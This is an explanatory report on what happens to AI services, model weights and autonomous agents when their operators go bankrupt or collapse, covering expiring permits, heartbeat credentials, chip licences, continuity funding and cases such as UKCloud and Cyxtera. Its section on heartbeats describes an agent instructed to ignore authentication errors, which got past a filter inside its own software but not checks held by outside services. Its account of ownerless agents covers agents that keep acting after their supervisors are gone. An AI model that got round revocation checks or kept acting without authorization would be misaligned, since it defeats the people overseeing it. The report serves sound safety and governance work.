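# Planning for AI systems when the organizations or societies running them collapse

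## What is left running when an operator fails

Every AI system depends on an organization that pays for it, supervises it and repairs it. That organization can go bankrupt, lose its staff, lose its buildings to a flood or a war, or disappear together with the state around it. Planning for such failures means deciding beforehand what should happen to what the organization leaves behind: services that people still use, software that still acts in the world, and stored files that somebody else could use to restart the system. The subject is new, and most of its vocabulary comes from insolvency law, safety engineering and emergency planning.

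The *operator* is whoever runs an AI system day to day, pays for it and can change or stop it. The operator is often a different company from the one that built the model.

### Services, files, agents and devices

Training a modern AI model produces a very large file of numbers, the *model weights*, which hold what the model has learned. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable computers and feeds it inputs, which anyone with the file and enough computers can do. Most people instead use a *hosted service*, a model they reach over a network while its weights stay on computers that the operator owns or rents from a cloud company.

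A hosted service keeps running for roughly as long as its hosting provider extends it credit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, closes a suspended account if the customer does not settle the bill within 30 days. After another 60 days, AWS makes the closure permanent and deletes the contents. Bankruptcy alone does not shut a service down. The chatbot company Character.AI told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its platform was still up while it sought a buyer under Chapter 11, the US procedure in which a company keeps operating under court supervision while it restructures or sells its assets.

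If the operator published its model's weights, gave a customer a copy, or had one stolen, those copies remain after the operator fails. Their holders no longer get the operator's corrections and advice, but they can keep running the model for as long as the hardware lasts.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over time with its own credentials, such as passwords, keys or money. It keeps working as long as a computer runs it, its passwords remain valid and its account holds funds. Any of these can outlast the people who arranged them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction about agents on blockchains, correctly observes that logging, oversight and liability all depend on the human who funds an agent and answers for it. Without that human, the agent becomes an *ownerless agent*, one that still runs although no person or organization supervises it or answers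 for it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal study, discusses systems that are ownerless because they are autonomous, even when anyone can trace their origins.

AI-driven devices, such as delivery robots, cars and some medical equipment, may carry the model on board. They can keep working until the battery runs down, a part breaks, or they need something from a server that has shut down. Which comes first depends on the design, and the owner may well not know until it happens.

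### The chain behind one service

Even a simple service has several organizations behind it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot for which one organization provides the model, another hosts it, a client developer adds safety filters and specialist knowledge, and users personalize it further. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) names the main parties as the developer, which creates and trains the model, the deployer, which adapts it to a particular use, and the user. None of them controls the whole chain. Users understand best how a failure would affect them, but they may know nothing about weaknesses further back. This makes planning difficult because a hospital knows how long it can manage without a service, but only the supplier knows how many months its own cash will last.

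The deployer and the developer also depend on the cloud company, the owner of the data centre and the lenders. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes some of these dependencies. CoreWeave rents out computers for AI work and keeps them in leased buildings, so in a power cut it may have to wait for the landlord and the utility. It lists the bankruptcy of data-centre owners among the events that could interrupt its service. It carries substantial debt and needs more capital to grow, and about 67% of its 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion came from Microsoft. The risk sections of annual reports are good evidence of who depends on whom, but poor evidence of how likely any failure is, because companies write them to cover everything that could conceivably go wrong.

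Each company in this chain relies on those above it for service and those below it for money, so a failure can start at either end. If the deployer fails, the user loses a working product even though the model and the data centre still work. If the developer withdraws its model, every deployer that can reach it only over a network loses access. A cloud company whose machines all work can still fail if a lender refuses to refinance its debt. And if a very large customer stops paying, the cloud company may fall behind on its rent, which puts small customers at risk even if they have paid every bill.

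Failed deployers also differ in what they have to pass on. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026), in a law-firm article on AI companies in bankruptcy, distinguish a company that possesses its own fine-tuned model (an existing model it has trained further for a special task) from one that holds only a limited licence to use somebody else's. A company with only a licence has no weights to pass on. Even a fine-tuned model is usually built on a closed model licensed from a third party.

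*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects reported ties between AI organizations from more than 13,000 public documents. After filtering, it covers 4,520 organizations and about 37,000 ties. Among companies, the best-connected tenth account for about 80% of the ties, and computing hardware is the most concentrated part of the network. The network forms clusters, but about 55% of the ties run between them. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic have ties to the most organizations outside their own clusters, so Cen and colleagues judge the network sensitive to the failure of these companies. Some ties form loops. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which has committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so trouble at OpenAI would hurt Microsoft both as an investor and as a seller. The map does not weight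 ties by their dollar value. The search also began from 36 model providers, which probably makes those firms look more central than they are.

### What still works afterwards

What survives a collapse matters more for planning than what caused it, because any plan has to rely on what remains. The table gives a rough typical case for each kind of collapse.

| Collapse | Courts | Money | Staff | Electricity | Communications |
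|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | Work normally | Short; creditors compete for it | Present at first, then leaving | Works while someone pays | Work normally |
| Natural disaster | Work outside the region | Mostly available | Displaced for days or weeks | Out locally | Patchy locally |
| War | Slow, or closed near the fighting | Scarce; banks may block transfers | Fled, drafted or dead | A target | A target |
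| Fall of a state | Absent or rival | Currency and banks may fail | Unpaid and scattered | Intermittent | Intermittent |

A single event can fall under more than one row. A war in which armies strike data centres can also bankrupt a company far from the front, and a flood can bankrupt a small firm without insurance. Still, planning for one row is very different from planning for another. In an ordinary bankruptcy, a planner can count on a judge, a working power grid and perhaps a few engineers who will stay for a month's pay. After a state collapses, the only safe assumption is that nobody will come to help, and only arrangements that need no one to carry them out will still work.

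### Stopping, continuing and handing over

Engineers have long had to decide what a machine should do when its controls fail. They design it to enter a *safe state*, the condition that does the least harm. A lift stops and keeps its brakes on, while a program that drafts letters shuts down and its users lose an afternoon of work.

Other systems must keep working at least until they can stop safely. An autopilot cannot halt in mid-air, and a driverless car should get out of traffic first. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, asks what people will do instead if they have to withdraw an AI system. After a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the company might suspend self-driving across the fleet. A court with a discriminatory sentencing program can let its judges sentence as they did before. Galinkin had harmful systems in mind, but the question applies equally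 to systems whose operator has vanished. It is easy to answer only where the old way of working survives. The court, for example, still needs judges who remember how to sentence without the program.

For an asset to outlive the operator, someone has to hold it. A *custodian* is a person or body that holds weights, data or keys on behalf of others. *Escrow* is a conditional form of custody. The owner deposits an asset with a third party, who releases it only in agreed circumstances, such as the supplier's bankruptcy.

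A *continuity plan* is a prepared and tested plan for keeping, moving or safely closing a service when its normal operation fails. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes an influential method. The planner begins with the *maximum tolerable outage* (NIST calls it "maximum tolerable downtime"), the longest interruption of an activity that the organization is willing to accept. An imaginary office in the guide can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 36 without answering inquiries.

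An office must restore its computers before it reaches the longest outage it can tolerate, because staff then need time to catch up. If it can tolerate 36 hours and needs six to clear the backlog, the system has to be back within 30. The planner must also decide how much recent data the office can afford to lose, which determines how often it makes backups. Faster recovery costs more, and NIST advises balancing the cost of recovery against the cost of the interruption. Essential US government functions must resume within 12 hours and be able to continue from another site for up to 30 days. Working by hand is typically acceptable only for short disruptions.

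NIST wrote its guidance for organizations that survive the disruption. Staff activate the plan and follow it until normal operation resumes. If an operator has ceased to exist, there may be nobody to activate its plan and no normal operation to return to, so the customer has to plan for the supplier's absence.

### A hospital after one hour, one week and three months

In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department sees 240 patients a day. A small company supplies its triage model, which reads each new patient's notes and suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar healthcare chain, in which one organization trains a language model and an app developer fine-tunes it. The hospital's supplier runs the fine-tuned model on rented computers. On a separate prepaid server, it also runs an agent that books follow-up appointments through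 a login to the hospital's calendar.

A nurse takes two minutes to sort each patient with the model and five without it. The hospital cannot stop triage at all, but it estimates that its nurses could manage without the model for ten days. Then the supplier runs out of money, and the cloud company suspends the supplier's account. Suppose AWS's timetable applies.

After one hour, about ten patients have arrived, and the nurses have gone back to the printed protocol, which has added 30 minutes of work. Nobody at the hospital knows yet whether this is a fault or the end of the company, because the help line could go unanswered for an hour in either case.

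After one week the extra work totals 84 hours, the equivalent of more than two full-time posts, and three of the ten days remain. The fine-tuned weights are intact in the suspended account, where the service cannot run and AWS's rules prevent anyone from deleting anything. Paying the whole debt by credit card would restore the service within minutes, but the account belongs to the supplier, so the hospital needs help from someone with authority over it, perhaps a court-appointed trustee. The developer of the underlying model may also have ended the supplier's licence by then. If the supplier had placed the weights and setup instructions in escrow, the hospital could be installing them elsewhere by now, provided it had its own licence and engineers. The booking agent is still filling clinic slots from a patient list that stopped updating a week ago. Nobody has revoked its login because the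 supplier had always managed that.

AWS closes the account on day 30 and makes the closure permanent on day 90. By then the weights are gone, along with any patient records stored beside them. A buyer who appears at this point can acquire the supplier's name and perhaps its contracts. If a departing engineer took a copy of the weights home, that copy still works, and no one is tracking it. The hospital has either switched to another product or found the money for two more nurses. The agent stops when its prepaid credit runs out.

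The timetable would not have mattered if the hospital had kept the whole model on a machine in its own building. The hospital would still get triage suggestions, but nobody would be there to correct them when the patients or treatments changed.

### Five answers

There are five main proposals for such situations. The most cautious is to let a system run only on an *expiring permit*, which lapses unless someone renews it, so that the system stops by default. People who worry more about users, such as nurses and patients, would keep the service running until those users can move to another. A more conventional proposal is to leave the matter to the bankruptcy courts, which can already oversee the sale or closure of a business. A fourth is for the operator to state, before it fails, whether a custodian should preserve, publish or destroy the model's weights. The most permissive is to let agents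 carry on without their operator, on terms it set before it failed.

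## Stop by default unless someone renews permission

Plans for shutting down a dangerous AI system usually begin with somebody noticing that something is wrong. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a fairly full plan, with measures that range from blocking particular users to limiting how often anyone can query a model to withdrawing the model altogether. It advises developers to keep a dedicated team ready to use these measures. The plan works only if the developer still exists and still controls access. Once the staff have left, there may be nobody to shut the system down, even if the shutdown mechanism still works.

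An AI system with an expiring permit runs only as long as someone keeps renewing the permit. People renew it in ordinary times, and if a collapse leaves nobody to do so, the system stops without anyone having to press a stop button. Expiring permits also stop systems that everyone has forgotten. A bankruptcy trustee can switch off only the agents the trustee knows about, and nobody was keeping track of the hospital's booking agent.

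Wrongly stopping a system is also usually easier to repair than wrongly letting it run. A stopped system's weights and data remain, so someone can usually restart it, although some interruptions do lasting harm. If an agent runs for a month without an owner, nobody can take back its payments, deletions and messages.

AI agents currently tend to keep their permissions by default. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and permissions between tasks, found mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for revoking it during operation or letting it expire. So an agent may still have access to a user's accounts long after the user's consent has lapsed, and usually nothing detects this.

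### From watchdog timers to heartbeats

The simplest device of this kind is the watchdog timer, a counter inside a machine that runs down towards zero. Working software resets it every second or so. If the software hangs, the counter reaches zero and the timer restarts the machine or puts it into a safe state. But a watchdog cannot detect an absent owner, because an agent's software keeps resetting the timer even after the agent's company has dissolved.

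With an expiring permit, the services an AI agent uses check whether it still has permission to act. Someone with authority signs a small digital file that names the agent, lists what it may do and gives an end time. The agent presents this file with every request, and the service, such as a bank or a hospital calendar, checks that the signature is valid and the permit has not expired. This check does not depend on the agent's cooperation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a permanent record of each agent, including its owner, and giving the agent only narrow, short-lived authority.

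A common type of login token lasts between 15 minutes and an hour. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a way to cut this to seconds for groups of agents that work under a coordinating agent. Every ten seconds, the coordinator signs a "heartbeat", a short timestamped message. Each sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat to every request. The service uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age and a stored key to check the signature, so it does not need to contact anyone. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, every sub-agent loses access within about 40 seconds of the coordinator's last heartbeat, plus any clock error.

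Deochake tested a version with a 20-second limit on five agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. After he killed the coordinator, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds, and their tokens had almost an hour left. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. When he told an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on, the services refused all ten of its attempts, whereas 20 calls went through when the only safeguard was a filter inside the agent's own software. The experiment was small and the model is old, but the refusal happens outside the agent, so the result should hold for more capable models, provided they cannot steal the coordinator's signing key.

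Heartbeats alone cannot detect an operator's collapse, because they show only that the coordinating agent is running, and it may still be running on a prepaid server after the company is gone. The scheme also needs a renewal that only a responsible person can give, such as a weekly signature without which the coordinator cannot produce heartbeats. If an engineer writes a script to supply the signature, the permit again works only as a watchdog timer.

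### Work already under way

Agents hand work to other agents, so a stop has to reach those agents too. Deochake shut down the top agent in a four-level hierarchy of 49, all controlled by one operator, and the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), points out that when several organizations put agents into a shared environment, none of them can control the whole environment alone. If a failed company's agent has passed a job to another company's agent, the second agent stops only if its own operator has agreed to check the first company's permit.

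Jobs can also keep running after the agent that created them has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller cancels the task and revokes the agent's token, and the process exits. But the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through when the controller only cancelled the task or only retired the authority in its own central record. The action failed once the provider itself had a "fence", a rule to refuse anything that depends on the retired authority.

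A service should check permits when it accepts a job and again when it pays, sends or deletes anything. It should also check whose permit the job depends on. Zhu and Wang's worker serves two clients, so shutting it down because one has disappeared would wrongly stop the other's work.

Even a very short permit leaves a fast agent time to do damage. Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a 60-second delay in revoking access allows about 6,000 unauthorized calls at 100 calls a second. At that rate, a 24-hour permit allows 8.6 million calls. A permit for an agent that spends money therefore needs a spending limit as well as an end time.

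### Licences for chips

All these checks depend on services that the agent needs. They do little to stop someone who has a copy of the weights and runs the model on private computers, because that person can remove any check in the software. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for openly released models. Some researchers therefore propose building the permit into the chip.

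*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how such a licence could work. A licence provider issues a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. The chip counts its operations and, once it has used up the allowance, shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another key. The proposal is called *offline licensing* because the chip needs no constant connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a update to the firmware (built-in software) of existing chips could add a minimal version within a year, if the chips already have certain common security features. Attackers might defeat it, but the equipment could be expensive and the attack hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

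These proposals are designed to control large training runs and smuggled chips, and they fit abandoned systems less well. Because the allowance is measured in computation rather than time, a month's allowance at full load lasts ten months at a tenth of the load. A small abandoned agent on a lightly used machine could therefore keep running for most of a year. A licence meant for abandoned systems would also need an end date, and the chip would need a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

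### How long a permit should last

Short permits can stop healthy systems, because a broken network or a crashed server can prevent renewal. Suppose such outages happen λ times a year and last m hours on average, and the operator renews so often that the permit has nearly its full length of T hours left when an outage begins. If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, a common first assumption, a fraction e^(−T/m) of outages last longer than T, causing about λ·e^(−T/m) false stops a year. If the operator disappears for good, the system runs for at most T more hours.

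With four outages a year (λ = 4) that last six hours on average (m = 6), the figures are as follows.

| Permit length, and longest ownerless run | False stops a year | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.4 | one every 3–4 months |
| 6 hours | 1.5 | one every 8 months |
| 24 hours | 0.07 | one every 14 years |
| 72 hours | 0.00002 | one every 40,000 years |

Each extra 14 hours of permit length cuts false stops tenfold, so on these assumptions there is little reason to choose a permit of one hour or of several weeks. If a false stop costs F, an hour of ownerless running costs H, and the operator has a probability p of disappearing in a given year, the permit length with the lowest expected cost is T = m·ln(λF/(m·p·H)). With F = $10,000, H = $1,000 and p = 2%, the best permit lasts about 35 hours. If ownerless running is a hundred times as costly, the best length falls only to about 7 hours,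 so an operator can choose a sensible length even with quite poor estimates of the danger.

The formula needs a good estimate of how long outages last, and its estimate is poor for disasters. Under the exponential assumption, an outage that has already lasted three days should end in another six hours on average. After an earthquake, an outage that has lasted three days may continue for weeks. If the example also includes one disaster every 20 years that prevents renewal for two weeks on average, disasters alone cause a false stop about every 25 years with a 72-hour permit, instead of the 40,000 years in the table. A month-long permit would outlast most of these disasters, but it would also let an abandoned system run for a month. A disaster also stops every system in the region at about the same time, when people may need them most.

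The same choice arises in Deochake's scheme on a scale of seconds. A healthy group of agents freezes after 40 seconds without heartbeats, which he calls unacceptable for critical work. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats in transit, raising the maximum age from 10 to 30 seconds cut wrongful refusals from 1.11% to 0.15%, and sending heartbeats by two routes cut them to 0.01%. These remedies deal with scattered losses, but two routes through the same building fail together if it floods.

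A better remedy for disasters is to let someone nearby renew the permit. For example, the hospital's duty manager could extend the triage model's permit one day at a time while the supplier can't be reached. This still serves the permit's purpose, which is to make sure a responsible person is present.

Renewing permission by hand adds a new cause of failure, because people forget. Someone who has to sign every week and misses 1% of the dates causes a false stop about every two years, far more often than the ordinary outages do with a 24-hour permit. If a deputy can also sign, and forgets just as often but independently, a false stop happens about once every 190 years.

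### Drones that lose their link

A drone that loses its radio link in mid-air has no supervisor and cannot just switch itself off. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator to air traffic controllers, describes how to handle this. Some aircraft automatically change their radar code to 7400 to alert controllers to the lost link, then follow a programmed flight plan. At a minimum, the plan should include a route, altitudes, places to circle, communications procedures and points chosen in advance for ending the flight if recovery is not feasible. Controllers look up the aircraft's plan and coordinate other traffic as needed. If nobody can restore the link, the flight must end. The FAA moved the procedure into its standing orders for controllers when the notice expired in 2017.

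The European Union's product rules (2025) include this duty. In three classes, which cover drones of up to 25 kg, an untethered drone must have a "reliable and predictable method" for recovering a lost link or, if that fails, must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. For the lightest class, under 250 g, the manufacturer only has to describe in the instructions what the drone will do if it loses its link. On 3 December 2026, the United States was still reviewing its final rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

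Agents could follow a similar sequence. When its permit is close to expiring, an agent would try to reach its operator, stop accepting new work, finish or cancel what it had begun, and then shut down. It would also need an equivalent of code 7400 to tell the businesses it deals with that nobody is supervising it. But agents have no counterpart to the air traffic controller, a trained person who is already watching and already has the plan.

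### Mines that must stop working

Mines are a closer match for total abandonment, because an army may lay them and never return. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, limits this danger. Its strictest timing rules cover anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. Manufacturers must design these so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. As a back-up, each mine must also stop working once an essential part, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

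These are design requirements, and field performance may be worse. States could also delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. Even so, the rule improves on most AI proposals because it sets a permitted failure rate, which a tester can check, and because its back-up relies on something running out, which requires no working electronics and no decision. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a prepaid balance with no automatic top-up.

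For anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, the treaty lets an army either use mines that meet the same limits or fence, mark and guard the area and clear the mines before leaving, unless another state's forces take over those duties. It excuses an army from guarding and clearing if enemy action has forced it out and made compliance impossible. This exception is reasonable, but it shows why a promise to clean up is weak protection against collapse: the people who made the promise may be unable to keep it. A mine that needs a battery to work will stop working when the battery runs down, no matter who controls the area.

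### Who controls renewal

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the power to refuse renewal as an advantage of chip licences. A central authority could approve or deny renewals according to current risks, which would give governments or international bodies a "pause button" for chips already in use. But this power would also threaten a hospital in a country on bad terms with the authority, which could refuse renewal to win a trade dispute or to favour its own companies. If the authority itself collapsed, every chip that depended on it would stop when its allowance ran out, which is a serious defect in a plan for surviving collapse.

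How much new power a permit creates depends on where the model runs. A cloud company can already suspend a customer's account, so a permit for a hosted service adds little. If the hospital keeps the whole model on its own machine, a permit that outsiders control gives them a veto they didn't have before. But most permits need no outside authority. An operator can issue them for its own agents, and a customer can issue them for any agent it allows into its systems.

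Where outsiders must be involved, several of them can share the power to renew. If any one of three key-holders can renew, nobody can shut the system down alone, but one careless holder can keep an abandoned system alive. Requiring two of the three prevents any one holder from doing either. It is also fairly reliable. If each holder has a 5% chance of being out of reach on the renewal date, independently of the others, renewal fails 0.7% of the time, compared with 5% for a single holder. Three holders in the same city would not be independent in a war. A longer permit also gives the losing side time to go to court before the system stops, but a system without an owner would run for longer too.

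These safeguards address the objection reasonably well for agents. Chip licences are harder to share out, because one refusal could halt every system that runs on the chips, whoever owns it. The countries with the most reason to demand a key would also be the ones the export-control version is meant to restrict.

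## Keep the service running until users can move

An expiring permit protects the public from a system that nobody supervises, but it doesn't help the people who were relying on the system when it stopped. Protecting them is the first reason to keep the service running. They did not choose the operator's lenders and could rarely see its accounts. Many, such as patients in an emergency department, never knew the operator existed.

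There are already many such people. Wee (2026), in *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, reports that about half of England's National Health Service (NHS) trusts have AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays, and that 86% of UK financial firms use AI. Neither figure shows how many of them could manage without it. Radiologists can still read X-rays unaided, though the queue will grow. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect such fallbacks to weaken as AI displaces workers, leaving people fewer chances to step in. They also argue that AI is becoming essential to running US power grids, transport and communications. If a water utility's control system fails, homes may lose their water supply, which is more serious than the unneeded fraud alert a customer might get when a bank's model fails.

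Supporters of continuity want the service to last long enough for users to move elsewhere or for someone to close it safely, even if the company fails and its shareholders lose everything. That requires money for computers and wages, staff who know the system, the encryption keys and licences, and enough time. The failures of two companies that hosted other people's computing show where these resources can come from.

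### UKCloud, where the state paid

UKCloud, a British cloud company that served only the public sector, lost £16.5 million on revenue of £38.2 million in the year to March 2020 (Trendall, 2022, *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services as UKCloud customers hit*). Government departments, NHS trusts and police forces depended on it, some of them through other software firms. Public bodies kept signing contracts until shortly before it collapsed. Computer Weekly listed a 12-month Ministry of Defence contract that began on 1 October 2022, and another to supply disaster recovery to a county council.

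On 25 October, a court ordered UKCloud's liquidation at the request of its directors. It put the official receiver, a government official who handles liquidations, in control and appointed two managers from the accounting firm EY to help him. The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of the British government, promised to cover the receiver's costs and any claims against him, and provided £20 million in working capital. The ministry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2022-23* (2023) dates the promise on claims to 17 October, eight days before the court order, so officials had prepared for the failure. In *Notification of Contingent Liabilities*, Quin (2022), the minister responsible, told Parliament that a normal liquidation could not have protected public services in this way.

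Customers paid too. The managers first promised them business as usual, but about a week into November they raised prices roughly sevenfold, backdated to the start of the month, because the liquidator could not legally run the company at a loss. Customers who refused to pay had no guarantee that even critical services would continue. Before the collapse, one software supplier to the NHS had worked out that moving would take three months, while the government expected to provide funding for about six weeks.

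The rescue lasted longer than that. By 22 February 2023, four months after the court order, UKCloud's services had ended and its customers had moved to other suppliers, according to the Insolvency Service's *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*. In *Contingent Liabilities*, Quin (2023) reported "no unexpected disruptions to public services". That wording does not rule out expected disruptions, and Quin was describing his own department's rescue. The government's chief commercial officer gave a less positive account in evidence for the Public Accounts Committee's *Government's relationship with digital technology suppliers* (2025), recalling "real challenges and business continuity issues" after a local hosting provider went bust. He did not name the company. UKCloud is the most likely candidate, though his dates fit it only loosely.

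Trendall (2024) reports in *Cabinet Office counts cost of UKCloud collapse* that the Cabinet Office had recovered £2.5 million of its £20 million by May 2024. The net cost of £17.5 million was well below the £40 million officials had initially thought possible. According to The Stack's figures, it was still more than the £11.7 million public bodies had spent with UKCloud in 2021–22, although some public services also used UKCloud through other firms.

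### Cyxtera, where the lenders paid

Cyxtera rented out space in data centres, where customers kept their own machines. It had 60 sites, 2,300 customers and revenue of $746 million in 2022, according to Data Center Frontier's *Colocation Provider Cyxtera Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*. *Cyxtera Technologies Hits Ch. 11 With $200M DIP Loan* (Lever, 2023) reports that the company had $40 million in cash and $1 billion in debt when it filed for Chapter 11 on 4 June 2023. The cash equalled about 20 days of revenue. Rising interest rates had doubled the annual cost of its debt to about $76 million, and most of its loans were due in 2024.

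Some of Cyxtera's existing lenders committed up to $200 million to keep it operating. The court let the company draw up to $54 million of this before final approval of the whole loan. Cyxtera announced that it could keep paying its staff, and could pay suppliers in full for anything they delivered after the filing. Its management continued to run the data centres under court supervision, and the company said service was not interrupted. The investment firm Brookfield later bought the data centres for $775 million, according to ElevenFlo's *Brookfield Buys Cyxtera Data Centers for $775M*. With a buyer taking over, Cyxtera's customers never faced a common deadline to leave, unlike UKCloud's.

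The lenders had good commercial reasons to pay. Cyxtera already owed them a great deal, a data centre full of paying customers is worth more than an empty one, and their agreement with Cyxtera let them take control of the company. UKCloud had been losing money on its operations for years, so a lender had much less to protect. An AI company that sells its service for less than it costs to run is closer to UKCloud, unless somebody wants its technology or customer list.

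Lenders can also end a service. The software company Builder.ai became insolvent in 2025 after a lender took most of its money. We found few published details of what happened to its customers' unfinished projects.

### The continuity-funding gap

A failing operator may have some money left for an orderly exit, but not enough. Wee calls the missing amount the *continuity-funding gap*. It is the cost of maintaining the service, transferring it or shutting it down safely, less whatever money the law allows someone to spend on this before it is too late. In the simplest case this is

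G = c·t − A

where c is the monthly cost of running the service, t is the number of months needed to move the users or close down, and A is the money available. If G is zero or less, there is no gap. One-off costs, such as installing a replacement, would be added to c·t.

Suppose the hospital's triage supplier serves 25 hospitals and spends $400,000 a month on computers, licences and staff. Its customers pay $150,000 a month in total. It has $900,000 in the bank, but a lender has first claim on $600,000 of that, so only $300,000 is usable. The size of the funding gap depends mostly on how long the hospitals need to move.

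| Plan | Months | Money needed | Money usable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close safely without moving anyone | 1 | $400,000 | $450,000 | None |
| Move customers who have prepared | 2 | $800,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Move customers who have not prepared | 4 | $1.6 million | $900,000 | $700,000 |
| Move customers when replacements are scarce | 8 | $3.2 million | $1.5 million | $1.7 million |

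This supplier has enough money to shut down properly, but not enough to keep the service running until its customers have moved. Preparation that cuts the moving time from four months to two closes more than two-thirds of the gap, and the hospitals can do much of that work before anything goes wrong.

The timing of the funding matters as well as the total. The supplier loses $250,000 a month, so its usable cash lasts about 36 days, and the hospital can manage for another ten days without the model. A loan that a court approves on day 60 arrives two weeks too late, even if it is large enough. Cyxtera avoided this problem because its lenders had agreed on terms before the filing and the court released part of the money early.

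Raising prices can also close the gap. To fund four months by themselves, the triage supplier's customers would have to pay $325,000 a month, a little over twice the old price. If customers who provide half the revenue left at once and running costs stayed the same, the rest would have to pay more than four times the old price. This helps to explain UKCloud's sevenfold price increase. Most government departments had left UKCloud before it failed, so the remaining customers were probably sharing the cost of machines that had once served many more.

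### Exit plans and the right to switch

The European Union regulation *Digital operational resilience in the financial sector* (2022), usually called DORA, requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier's failure. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service to clients.

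DORA does not cover hospitals, but a DORA plan for the triage model would name a second supplier, record how long the move took in a rehearsal, and set out what the nurses do in the meantime. DORA's recitals also call for contracts with a mandatory transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service. A healthy supplier can honour that clause when a customer leaves over a dispute, but one with no cash cannot, so the customer's own preparations matter more than this clause.

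The EU Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then has up to 30 days to complete the move, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running, according to Hannes Snellman's *Switching between data processing services*. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can extend the move to as much as seven months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act*. Even without an extension, switching can take three months, which is about as long as the NHS supplier expected to need and much longer than the triage supplier's cash would last. The right is therefore most useful to customers who anticipate a provider's problems and start switching early.

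### Keeping contracts alive

Bank regulation offers a model for keeping the failing company's own suppliers. When a large bank fails, the authorities can put it through *resolution*, a procedure planned in advance that keeps essential functions such as payments running while they restructure or close the rest. Resolution would fail if the bank's technology suppliers all cancelled on the first day. DORA's recitals therefore require banks covered by the EU's resolution rules to have contracts that, as long as the bank keeps paying, suppliers cannot end, suspend or change merely because it is in resolution.

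AI companies could negotiate similar terms with their cloud provider and with the developer whose model they license. These terms would stop a worried supplier from dropping a customer that could still pay its bills. They would not have saved the hospital's service, because the triage company had stopped paying. A resolution plan for an AI service therefore needs a source of money as well as durable contracts.

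Customers can also negotiate *step-in rights*, which let them temporarily run a service if the supplier cannot. The hospital would need access to the supplier's cloud account, its encryption keys and someone who understood the software. The cloud company and the model's developer would have to agree beforehand, because the supplier cannot sign away their rights, and a bankruptcy court might still have to allow the takeover. Twenty-five hospitals sharing one system would also have to choose one hospital, or a contractor, to act for all of them. A large hospital group could plausibly manage this, but a single clinic would probably spend less on a second supplier.

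### Emergency operators for internet registries

ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's naming system, has gone further and hired replacement operators in advance. A registry runs a top-level domain such as .wed, the last part of a web address. If the registry fails, addresses under that domain could stop working even though the websites are still running. ICANN keeps three experienced organizations under five-year contracts: CIRA in Canada, CNNIC in China and Nominet in Britain. When a registry is at risk of failing, ICANN can declare an emergency and hand its essential work to one of them.

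ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* limits emergency operators to five functions, including making addresses resolve, running the registration system and depositing copies of the registry's data in escrow. They do not take over extras such as web hosting. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* gives a preferred limit of 12 months, though the operators can continue for as long as necessary.

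The scheme's first case was .wed, whose registry went out of business in 2017. Nominet was still looking after .wed when ICANN chose the scheme's current operators in 2019, according to Domain Incite's *CIRA replaces CORE as emergency backup registry*. Domain Name Wire reported that an emergency operator also took on .desi, which had about 1,900 addresses, while ICANN looked for a permanent successor. In July 2024 four more domains entered the scheme after their registry had apparently failed to pay its technical supplier. All four were dormant and had no outside customers (Murphy 2024, *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures*). These cases are good evidence that the handover works for small registries, but they provide little evidence about how it would work for a domain with millions of users.

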